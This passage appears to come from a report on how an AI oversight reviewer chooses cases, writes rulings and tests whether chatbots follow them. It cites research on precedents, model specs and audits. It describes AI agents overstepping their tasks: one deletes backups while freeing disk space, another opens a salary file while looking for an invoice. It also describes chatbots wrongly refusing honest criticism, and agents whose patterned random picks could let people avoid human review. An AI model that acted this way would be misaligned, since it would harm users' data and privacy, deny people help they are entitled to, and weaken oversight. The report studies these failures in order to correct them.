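| Criticism | Chance policy is wrong, from 0.1 to 0.3 | 720 | Moves into first place |
| Criticism | Chance of transfer, from 0.8 to 1 | 300 | None |
| Unstated limits | Severity weight, from 5 to 2 | 240 | Ties with criticism |
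| Unstated limits | Chance policy is wrong, from 0.5 to 0.2 | 240 | Ties with criticism |
| Reporting users | Chance of transfer, from 0.3 to 1 | 100 | None |
| Reporting users | Severity weight, from 10 to 50 | 150 | None |

Changing one input at a time can make a ranking look more stable than it is. If all four inputs for unstated limits were a fifth lower, its score would fall to about 246, and it would barely stay in the lead. Dividing by cost, as Park and colleagues do, could also change the order. If ruling on an agent's long transcript took three times as much work as ruling on a chatbot conversation, unstated limits would score 200 per unit of work, compared with 240 for criticism.

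But the order at the top matters less than the cut-off, because this reviewer will take the seven questions with the highest scores. Suppose the seventh-highest score is 150 and the eighth is 130. Criticism and unstated limits then both make the docket, whichever ranks higher, and reporting users falls well short.

The reviewer uses the 100 remaining short reviews to check scores that could cross the cut-off. For criticism, it reads 30 randomly chosen refusals and judges three wrong. That matches the guess of 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 percent, so the score could be from about 50 to 650, and the question might deserve first place or no ruling. Even 60 readings with the same error rate would leave an interval of about 4 to 21 percent, which still extends below the 6 percent the question needs to reach the cut-off.

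The count for unstated limits is more reliable. An AI search finds 800 agent transcripts that might raise the question. The reviewer checks the relevant passages in 40 of them, and 20 do raise it, which gives the estimate of 400. The true number could be from about 280 to 520, but the score would stay above 400 throughout that range. The search may have missed some transcripts, which would make the count too low. The last 30 short reviews go to questions with scores close to 150.

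### Choosing the transcript

The reviewer now needs a good vehicle for the question about unstated limits. Three candidates come from the search:

| Candidate | Clarity | Completeness of record | Privacy | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to find an invoice, an agent also opens a colleague's salary file | Raises a privacy rule too | Complete | Exposes the colleague's pay | Resembles 10 of the 20 |
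| Asked to free up disk space, an agent deletes old backups | Raises only this question | Complete, and matches the server's log | No personal data | Resembles 5 of the 20 |
| In a security exercise, an agent attacks a real company | Also depends on whether the agent thought the target was fictional | Several minutes missing | Contains the company's data | Resembles none of the others |

The reviewer should not add up marks for the four qualities, because a complete record can't make up for a second rule that would decide the case by itself. The reviewer should first reject any transcript with a gap that could change the outcome, or with private details that the published reasons would have to include. This test rules out the attack on the company. The salary file is the most typical candidate, but the reviewer could condemn the agent's conduct on privacy grounds without reaching the question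 about limits.

The deleted backups are therefore the best choice, although a ruling on them may not settle the more common cases, because deleting a file does more damage than reading one. If this difference lowered the chance of transfer from 0.6 to 0.4, the score would fall to 400, which is still enough for a place on the docket. The reviewer can reduce this problem by stating in the ruling whether the same reasons apply when an agent only reads a file.

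### Dividing the 12 rulings

The reviewer rules on the seven highest-scoring questions and on three drawn at random from the 23 other eligible questions, and holds two rulings for urgent matters.

Selecting seven of the rulings by score keeps publicity and the most frequent complainers from determining the whole docket. Scored rulings should make up a larger share once a year of results shows that the reviewer's estimates were roughly right. If the inputs are still guesses, that share should shrink, because a score is then little better than a vote among the panel members.

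The three random rulings protect against mistakes in the scores. A fixed scoring rule can miss the same kind of question every quarter. In the test by Park and colleagues, for example, the fuller rule never selected an answer whose fault was overstating how widely a finding applied. Drawing three of the 23 questions outside the top seven gives each of them a 13 percent chance of a ruling this quarter.

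Random rulings also improve later scores. The US tax authority uses its random audits to discover new kinds of non-compliance and to train the model that picks risky returns, according to Henderson and colleagues. Three rulings are too few to estimate any rate, but each one tests whether a question's low score was correct.

Such tests take time to become informative. If a quarter of the low-scoring questions deserved a ruling, three draws would have a 58 percent chance of including at least one of them, and twelve draws over a year about 97 percent. If only one in twenty did, a year of draws would miss them all more often than not. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make a similar calculation in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that auditors question AI researchers to check that they understand the work they have approved. At a failure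 rate of 25 percent, auditors would need 17 random audits for a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure. At 5 percent they would need 90, so they would have to rely more on warning signs.

Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop an audit that looks unnecessary, unless it was selected at random. The reviewer needs the same rule, or the panel will find reasons to skip dull questions. The panel may still replace a defective transcript with another that raises the same question.

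An ordinary random number generator should make the draws, not a language model. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told AI agents to randomly select about 1 percent of customer requests for human review. Every request the agents picked fitted a pattern in its number or identifier. Anyone who knew the pattern and could choose a request's identifier could have avoided review.

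With two rulings reserved, the reviewer can take an urgent case without delaying it until the next quarter or displacing a case already under way. The reviewer should define urgency in advance, for example as serious harm likely to recur before the next docket. Press coverage alone shouldn't qualify, because a single newspaper story would then be enough to give the question about reporting users a reserved ruling.

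If urgent matters arose independently at an average of one a quarter, two reserved places would be too few in about 8 percent of quarters, and one would be too few in about 26 percent. The Oversight Board used its expedited track for only 2 of its 65 decisions in 2024, both on the crisis that followed Venezuela's election. At that rate, one reserved place would nearly always be enough. A month before the quarter ends, the reviewer can give any unused places to the cases with the next-highest scores. If both places go unused for a year, the reviewer can reserve only one from then on.

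Overall, 58 percent of the docket is chosen by score, 25 percent at random and 17 percent for urgency. These shares are not unusual, though nobody has shown that they are the best ones. At the audit firms it inspects every year, the PCAOB chose 71 percent of audits by risk, 22 percent at random and 7 percent for special topics in 2019, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). In 2018 the shares were 85, 15 and 0 percent. The lottery that Epps and Ortman propose would supply between a fifth and just over a third of the Supreme Court's cases.

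### Signs that selection is failing

A reviewer should be suspicious if every ruling reverses the company. The scoring rule favours questions where the policy may be wrong, so some excess of reversals is normal. The reviewer can compare the results with its own predictions. If it gave each of the seven scored cases a 50 percent chance of reversal, it should expect to reverse all seven less than 1 percent of the time. If it does reverse all seven, either its estimates were too low, or obvious bugs got onto the docket, or the panel has begun to read every transcript against the company.

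The remedy is to have new readers judge the same transcripts without knowing what the panel decided, to fix any bugs, and to correct the estimates. No reversal rate is the right target. Appeals Centre Europe overturned platforms' removals of content in 52 percent of the cases it could review, while the Supreme Court overturns about three-quarters of the judgments it hears. An unbroken run of rulings for the company is just as suspicious, and the reviewer should then check who nominated the cases.

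A docket whose cases all come from one source or are all in one language suggests a problem with the supply of candidates. If 40 percent of the pool were in languages other than English, a random draw of 12 cases would be entirely in English about once in 460 quarters. Skilled nominators can also gradually take over a docket. Epps and Ortman cite research by Richard Lazarus, who found that expert advocates brought 5.8 percent of the cases the Supreme Court accepted in its 1980 Term and more than half by the late 2000s.

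The reviewer should record the source and language of every candidate and every chosen case, to find where cases from some groups drop out. If few candidates come from a group, the reviewer needs random draws from that part of the pool and readers who know the language. If a group's candidates arrive but never score well, the reviewer should check whether its severity weights reflect only the views of its current readers. Meanwhile, it can give neglected groups a better chance in the random draw.

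The random draws may also keep finding questions that were scored too low. After each random ruling, the reviewer should rescore the question using what it has learned. Suppose a question entered the draw with a score of 40, from 500 transcripts, a 0.1 chance that the policy was wrong, a severity weight of 1 and a 0.8 chance of transfer. If close study raised the chance of a wrong policy to 0.6, the score would rise to 240, well above the cut-off. The draws are meant to find surprises like this, but if two of the three random questions cross the cut-off in consecutive quarters, the reviewer should find out which input is repeatedly wrong and move two of the scored rulings to the random draw until it has corrected the error.

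Unexplained refusals are a warning sign because they can hide all the other problems. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors who decide against an audit write a short screening report that gives their evidence and reasons but does not judge the work. A docket reviewer could do the same for the 20 eligible questions that neither the scores nor the draw selected, giving the four inputs behind each score. If reasons are missing, the reviewer should write them before it opens the next docket. A tenants' union that thinks far more than one refusal in ten is wrong could then challenge that figure with its own transcripts.

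## Turning a ruling into policy and testing whether it generalises

If the reviewer rules that the chatbot should have written the tenant's review, the next tenant will still get a refusal until the company changes something. The company can act on a ruling in several ways, and each requires different content in the text, so the reviewer should find out which ones the company plans to use before writing the ruling.

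### Five routes from a ruling to changed behaviour

The company can rewrite the rule. For example, it might amend the rule against harassing private individuals to permit truthful criticism of someone's paid services. To support that change, the ruling has to state its principle in general terms, set limits, and explain how the principle ranks against the rules on privacy and threats. Otherwise the amendment may contradict another part of the policy.

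The company can also leave the rule unchanged and add the case beneath it as a worked example. The ruling must then include a short version of the facts without private details, an acceptable answer, and the facts that decided the case. Someone who sees only the tenant's example might think the broken boiler was important. A second example, in which the user also asks for the landlord's home address and the chatbot declines to include it, makes that mistake less likely.

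A third route is to have software search for past rulings that resemble a new request and put them in the model's prompt when it answers. This needs no retraining, so a company could apply a ruling within a day and withdraw it just as quickly. But a search for similar wording might not connect a complaint about a surgeon with one about a landlord, so each ruling should list the kinds of conversation it covers.

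New training data changes the model itself. The company writes or generates many conversations that apply the ruling, then trains the model on them. The ruling has to be clear enough for someone to write examples of what it allows and what it rules out. A mistake in training data is harder to undo than one in a prompt.

Finally, the company can change its enforcement, meaning the filters, monitors and human moderators around the model. If a filter blocks every hostile text that names a private person, the tenant will never see the review, even if a retrained model writes it. A filter needs a test that software can apply to the text alone, so it can look for a home address but can't check whether the boiler was really broken.

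### How broadly to write the ruling

A ruling that covers only this landlord will settle few other conversations, but one about honest speech in general will leave readers unsure how to apply it. Clark's *Scope and precedent* (2015) models this choice between narrow and broad rulings for the US Supreme Court, using two 2011 decisions as examples. One dealt narrowly with whether investors suing Halliburton had to prove what caused their losses before they could sue as a group. The other held that Wal-Mart's female employees had too little in common to sue together. That reasoning could affect almost any group lawsuit, but lower courts have to work out how much the people suing must have in common.

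In the model, cases lie along a line, as they do in Callander and Clark's. The Court decides a case at position q and chooses n, the vagueness of its opinion. When lower courts apply the opinion to a later case at position p, their interpretations vary by

variance = n + (p − q)² / n

The first term is the confusion that vague wording causes in every case, even an identical one. The second is the confusion added as the facts move away from the decided case. It grows faster when the opinion is precise, because lawyers can more easily argue that a precise opinion doesn't apply. If D² is the average squared distance between the decided case and future ones, the average variance is n + D²/n, which is smallest when n equals D.

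Suppose refusals to criticise private people have an average position of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the tenant's case is at 5. Then D² = 1.5² + 2² = 6.25, so the best n is 2.5. The table compares three versions of the ruling, with values of n chosen for illustration.

| Version of the ruling | n | Variance at 5 (the tenant's case) | Variance at 7 (a typical refusal) | Variance at 9 | Average |
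|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: help with a harsh review of a former landlord if the user describes specific faults in the flat and says they are true | 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Moderate: help criticise a named person's paid services if the user gives specific facts, says they are true and wants no private details | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Broad: do not refuse honest criticism just because it names a private person | 8 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

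The narrow version is clearest for the next tenant but offers very little guidance in distant cases. The broad version is almost equally vague for everyone.

If the reviewer had ruled on a typical refusal at position 7, the best n would have been 1.5 and the average variance 3. In general, Clark finds that a court should write narrowly in a typical case and broadly in an unusual one. Schauer instead recommends deciding an unusual case on narrow grounds. Their advice differs because Clark assumes that the court already knows which rule it wants and is unsure only how others will apply it, whereas Schauer doubts that one vivid case can teach a court the right rule. A reviewer who has read a random selection of related transcripts can therefore follow Clark's advice with some confidence, but one who has only a single strange incident should follow Schauer's.

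Clark also finds that a court should write more narrowly if it expects to return to the issue, because later cases can fill the gaps. The best next case is moderately different from the first. This applies to a reviewer with a new docket every quarter.

*Narrow versus broad judicial decisions* argues that judges who know little have a reason to rule broadly, because rulings influence which policies people adopt and therefore which ones courts later judge. This disputes the common view that such judges should rule narrowly. A broad ruling on chatbots would likewise produce new kinds of answers for the reviewer to examine, but if the ruling was wrong, it would harm the people named in those answers.

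Stevens (2020) argues in *Setting precedents without making norms?* that judges must give reasons but sometimes do better not to set a general norm. That may suit a first ruling on a new kind of agent, although a company would find it hard to train a model on reasons without a rule. The moderate version is a better start for the tenant's case. It should identify the facts that decided the case and the questions it leaves open, such as what to do when the user never says whether a complaint is true.

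### An experiment with precedents

Researchers have some early evidence that past cases can guide decisions better than written rules do. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared the two on two tasks. In the first, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In the second, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities and 60 from a survey platform. They split the second group into those who had only seen toxic posts and those who had also been targets of them.

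Participants in the rules condition saw the community's guidelines or a list of signs of toxicity, then made a decision. Those in the cases condition saw the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new case, along with the decision in each, and marked the cases that applied. The most common decision among the marked cases became the decision in the new case. The researchers counted a decision as accurate if it matched the community moderators' actual decision or the group's average rating. They repeated the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, in place of the participants.

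The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with cases than with rules, in percentage points.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These large gains come from small samples. The human result for r/Coronavirus is based on only ten comments, and the one for r/Games on twenty. The model also had an advantage in the cases condition because it made 15 separate judgments about each new case, but only one in the rules condition.

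Participants in the cases condition also gave their own verdict after reading the precedents, without having to follow them. In four of the five groups, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with rules. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, they were 20 points more accurate. Chen and Zhang suggest this community may differ because its moderators tolerate more ambiguous content.

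For most of the groups, then, the gain came from making the precedents binding. A company that adds the tenant's case to its policy as an example might see little change unless something makes readers or models apply it. The experiment's precedents were decisions without explanations, though, and a ruling that includes its reasons might persuade people more. The experiment also measured consistency with earlier decisions, so a community with consistently unfair moderators would have scored well.

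A reviewer that issues only 12 rulings a quarter would also struggle to find 15 similar ones on any question. Short reviews could supply enough cases, and the ruling would determine how to label them.

### Case repositories

Other work has built on the idea in Chen and Zhang's paper, which they first circulated in 2023. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build a collection of cases for AI models to draw on. They began with 33 requests for legal advice, many of them from Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts would change how an AI system should respond. For a question from a mobile games company, these facts included whether children played the games and whether advertisers collected data on the players.

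GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one of these facts at a time. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected data separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate five kinds of response to each case, from a refusal to a specific answer, for how appropriate and how harmful each would be.

The proposal covers how to build a repository but not whether one improves a model's answers. Its most useful part for a reviewer is the method of changing one fact of a case at a time. This can produce a near miss, which is a case that looks like the one in the ruling but should have a different result.

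### Combining principles with cases

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that training an AI model and guiding a judge are versions of the same problem. In both cases, people try to control decisions in situations nobody has yet described, using language that others must interpret. Caputo compares two ways of training models with two theories of law.

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, resembles Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret the law in light of values such as justice and fairness. The method's weakness is vagueness, since an instruction to be "just" leaves the model to decide what justice requires. Training on decided cases resembles Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. People who disagree about principles can often agree on a case, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.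 For example, they might all want stricter rules for internet users who are children, but for different reasons.

Sunstein acknowledges the main objection to analogies, which is that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so somebody needs a theory of which similarities matter. Caputo finds this problem in the work on case repositories, where experts choose which facts to vary and may leave out ones that other people consider important. No one can fully predict how a model will extend the cases to a new one, and adding enough examples to cover almost every situation would be impractical.

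Caputo proposes combining the two methods. Members of the public would choose principles, a model would generate cases that test them, and people would decide those cases and give reasons. Answers shared by people who started from different principles would become fixed points for training. Caputo offers no experiments and says the proposal would need testing. Still, the argument supports including both a principle and a set of contrasting cases in a ruling, since each makes up for a weakness in the other.

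### A court for AI

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes an AI Court. Citizens would help write a constitution for AI, and anyone who thought a system had violated it could bring a case. The court would publish its decisions in a repository, and developers would have to train their most capable models on the constitution and the latest case law. The law could reward compliance with protection from liability or punish violations with fines, and independent auditors could check the results.

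In Abiri's example, the court finds that a lending system unfairly rejected qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Later models would learn from that decision in training. They could also cite it when deciding on a loan, so an applicant could argue that the precedent was wrong or didn't apply.

Abiri concedes that courts can't easily see how a model reached a decision, and that retraining every deployed model after each ruling would be too expensive, so case law would mostly shape new models. This delay is less serious now that companies replace their models within months, and precedents in the prompt could guide deployed models until then. A harder problem is that a model may cite a precedent but have reached its answer in some other way. An auditor could check by removing the precedent and seeing whether the answer changes.

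Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and assumes that training on a constitution works as its developers claim. The proposal would also leave the court with the same gaps as any reviewer who relies on complaints.

### Examples in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec shows how a company uses examples in a current policy. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* consisted mostly of direct instructions to the model, with commentary in separate blocks. OpenAI rewrote it on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version therefore groups its guidance under five values, including harm minimisation and honesty.

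According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also added a section on how a model should use context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people want, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds examples, but Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of them have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Such examples are bad vehicles because more than one reason leads to the same answer. Rulings on outputs chosen as clean vehicles could supply better examples.

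Rewriting the document doesn't immediately change the models. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

### How companies and outsiders measure adherence

The OpenAI tests by Guo and Wolfe, from March 2026, measured adherence to an earlier version of the Model Spec with 596 prompts covering 225 important clauses. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The prompt has a short marking guide, under which only a single haiku complies.

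An AI grader reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the guide, then scores the response from 1 to 7. Only a 6 or 7 counts as compliance. To check the guides, the researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts under each guide. When the two differed, a person worked out whether the guide, the grader or the human label was wrong.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each clause is or how often it applies in real use. The tests also average fewer than three prompts per clause, which is too few to show whether one ruling has changed the model's behaviour.

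*SpecEval* used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It focused on whether each company's models followed that company's policies, as judged by a model from the same company. Failing such a test is strong evidence of a problem, but passing is weaker evidence of compliance because both models may misread the policy in the same way.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has tested a given behaviour at all. It found that OpenAI's published report on one coding model discussed destructive actions on data but didn't clearly include a test of whether the model paused for approval when it should. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an incident is isolated or part of a wider pattern. A reviewer who wants to know whether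 a ruling worked will therefore need a separate test.

### Setting transcripts aside

The test has to start before the panel writes its ruling, or the panel might unintentionally shape the ruling to fit the test transcripts. A staff member who won't help write the ruling should draw the transcripts and keep them from the panel and the company.

If one in ten of the 3,000 refusals to criticise private people was wrong, as the reviewer guessed when scoring the questions, a simple random draw of 20 would include only about two in which the chatbot should have helped. Staff can instead sort the refusals by their facts, then randomly draw 20 similar transcripts, in which the user describes specific faults in a paid service and says they are true, and 20 near misses, in which the user also wants a home address, admits to exaggerating, or is criticising someone who sells nothing. If the pool contains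 too few, staff can change one fact in a real transcript and label the copy as edited.

They also draw 20 conversations about something the ruling shouldn't affect, such as drug doses, to check whether the company has made the chatbot more or less cautious in general.

### Testing the ruling on people

Once the ruling is final, four readers who had no part in it judge the 40 transcripts about criticism. Two use only the old policy, and two also use the ruling. The panel decides all 40 without seeing the readers' answers.

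Suppose the readers with the old policy agree on 26 of the 40 transcripts, and those with the ruling agree on 34. Some of that agreement is luck. If every reader would have the chatbot help in half of the transcripts, two readers would agree about half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two readers, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

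The ruling raises kappa from (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.3 to (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.7.

Readers can agree on a wrong answer, so the reviewer also has to count errors. Suppose the panel decides that the chatbot should help in all 20 similar transcripts and none of the near misses. With the old policy, each reader would say it should help in 12 similar transcripts and 8 near misses, making 16 errors. With the ruling, each would say it should help in 18 similar transcripts and 2 near misses, making 4 errors.

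If the panel rewrites the ruling to correct those errors, it needs fresh transcripts to test the new version. Staff should therefore set aside twice as many transcripts as the first test requires.

### Testing the changed chatbot

After the company changes its policy, the reviewer runs all 60 prompts on the old and new versions of the chatbot, five times each. A prompt counts as helped if the chatbot helps in at least three of the five runs. For an agent, the reviewer also has to restore the files and tools the agent had at the start.

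This produces 600 answers, and reviewing them all would use up every short review in the worked example's quarter. An AI grader will therefore have to mark most of them. The reviewer can check the grader against answers that people already labelled, as Guo and Wolfe did with their marking guides.

The table shows some possible results. Each number is how many of the 20 transcripts or prompts in a group would get help. The readers' figures are given per reader.

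| Result | Readers, similar | Readers, near misses | Chatbot, similar | Chatbot, near misses | Chatbot, drug doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Ruling works | 18 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 12 |
| Ruling too narrow | 13 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Ruling too broad | 19 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Chatbot memorised the case | 18 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Chatbot less cautious in general | 18 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 18 |

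If the ruling is too narrow, readers apply it to landlords but still have to guess about surgeons, so they do little better than before. If it is too broad, both the readers and the chatbot help with near misses. In either case, the panel has to rewrite the ruling.

When the chatbot has only memorised the case, it does badly on similar requests even though the readers do well. It writes the tenant's review when given the original prompt but refuses if the broken boiler becomes a leaking roof. The ruling is sound, but the company needs more varied training data. Testing only the chatbot would not distinguish this fault from a ruling that is too narrow, because the chatbot refuses most similar requests in both cases.

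In the last row, help with similar requests rises by 14 out of 20, or 70 percentage points. But help with drug doses, which the ruling did not address, also rises, by 30 points. If the company's other changes affected both topics equally, the ruling accounts for about 40 of the 70 points. The Oversight Board had no such comparison when it measured the rise in posts with the Iranian slogan.

Groups of 20 are large enough to catch a ruling that has clearly failed, but too small to detect minor faults reliably. If the chatbot wrongly helps with 2 of the 20 near misses, its true error rate on near misses could be from about 1 to 32 percent. Where a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone, the reviewer needs a much larger set of near misses.

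The human part of the test alone takes 160 readings, so testing all 12 rulings in a quarter would take 1,920, more than three times the reviewer's supply of short reviews. The reviewer could run the full test on the one or two rulings that affect the most conversations, and use two readers and ten transcripts for the others. It should also keep some transcripts unused for the next version of the chatbot, because a change that worked in one model may not carry over to its replacement.
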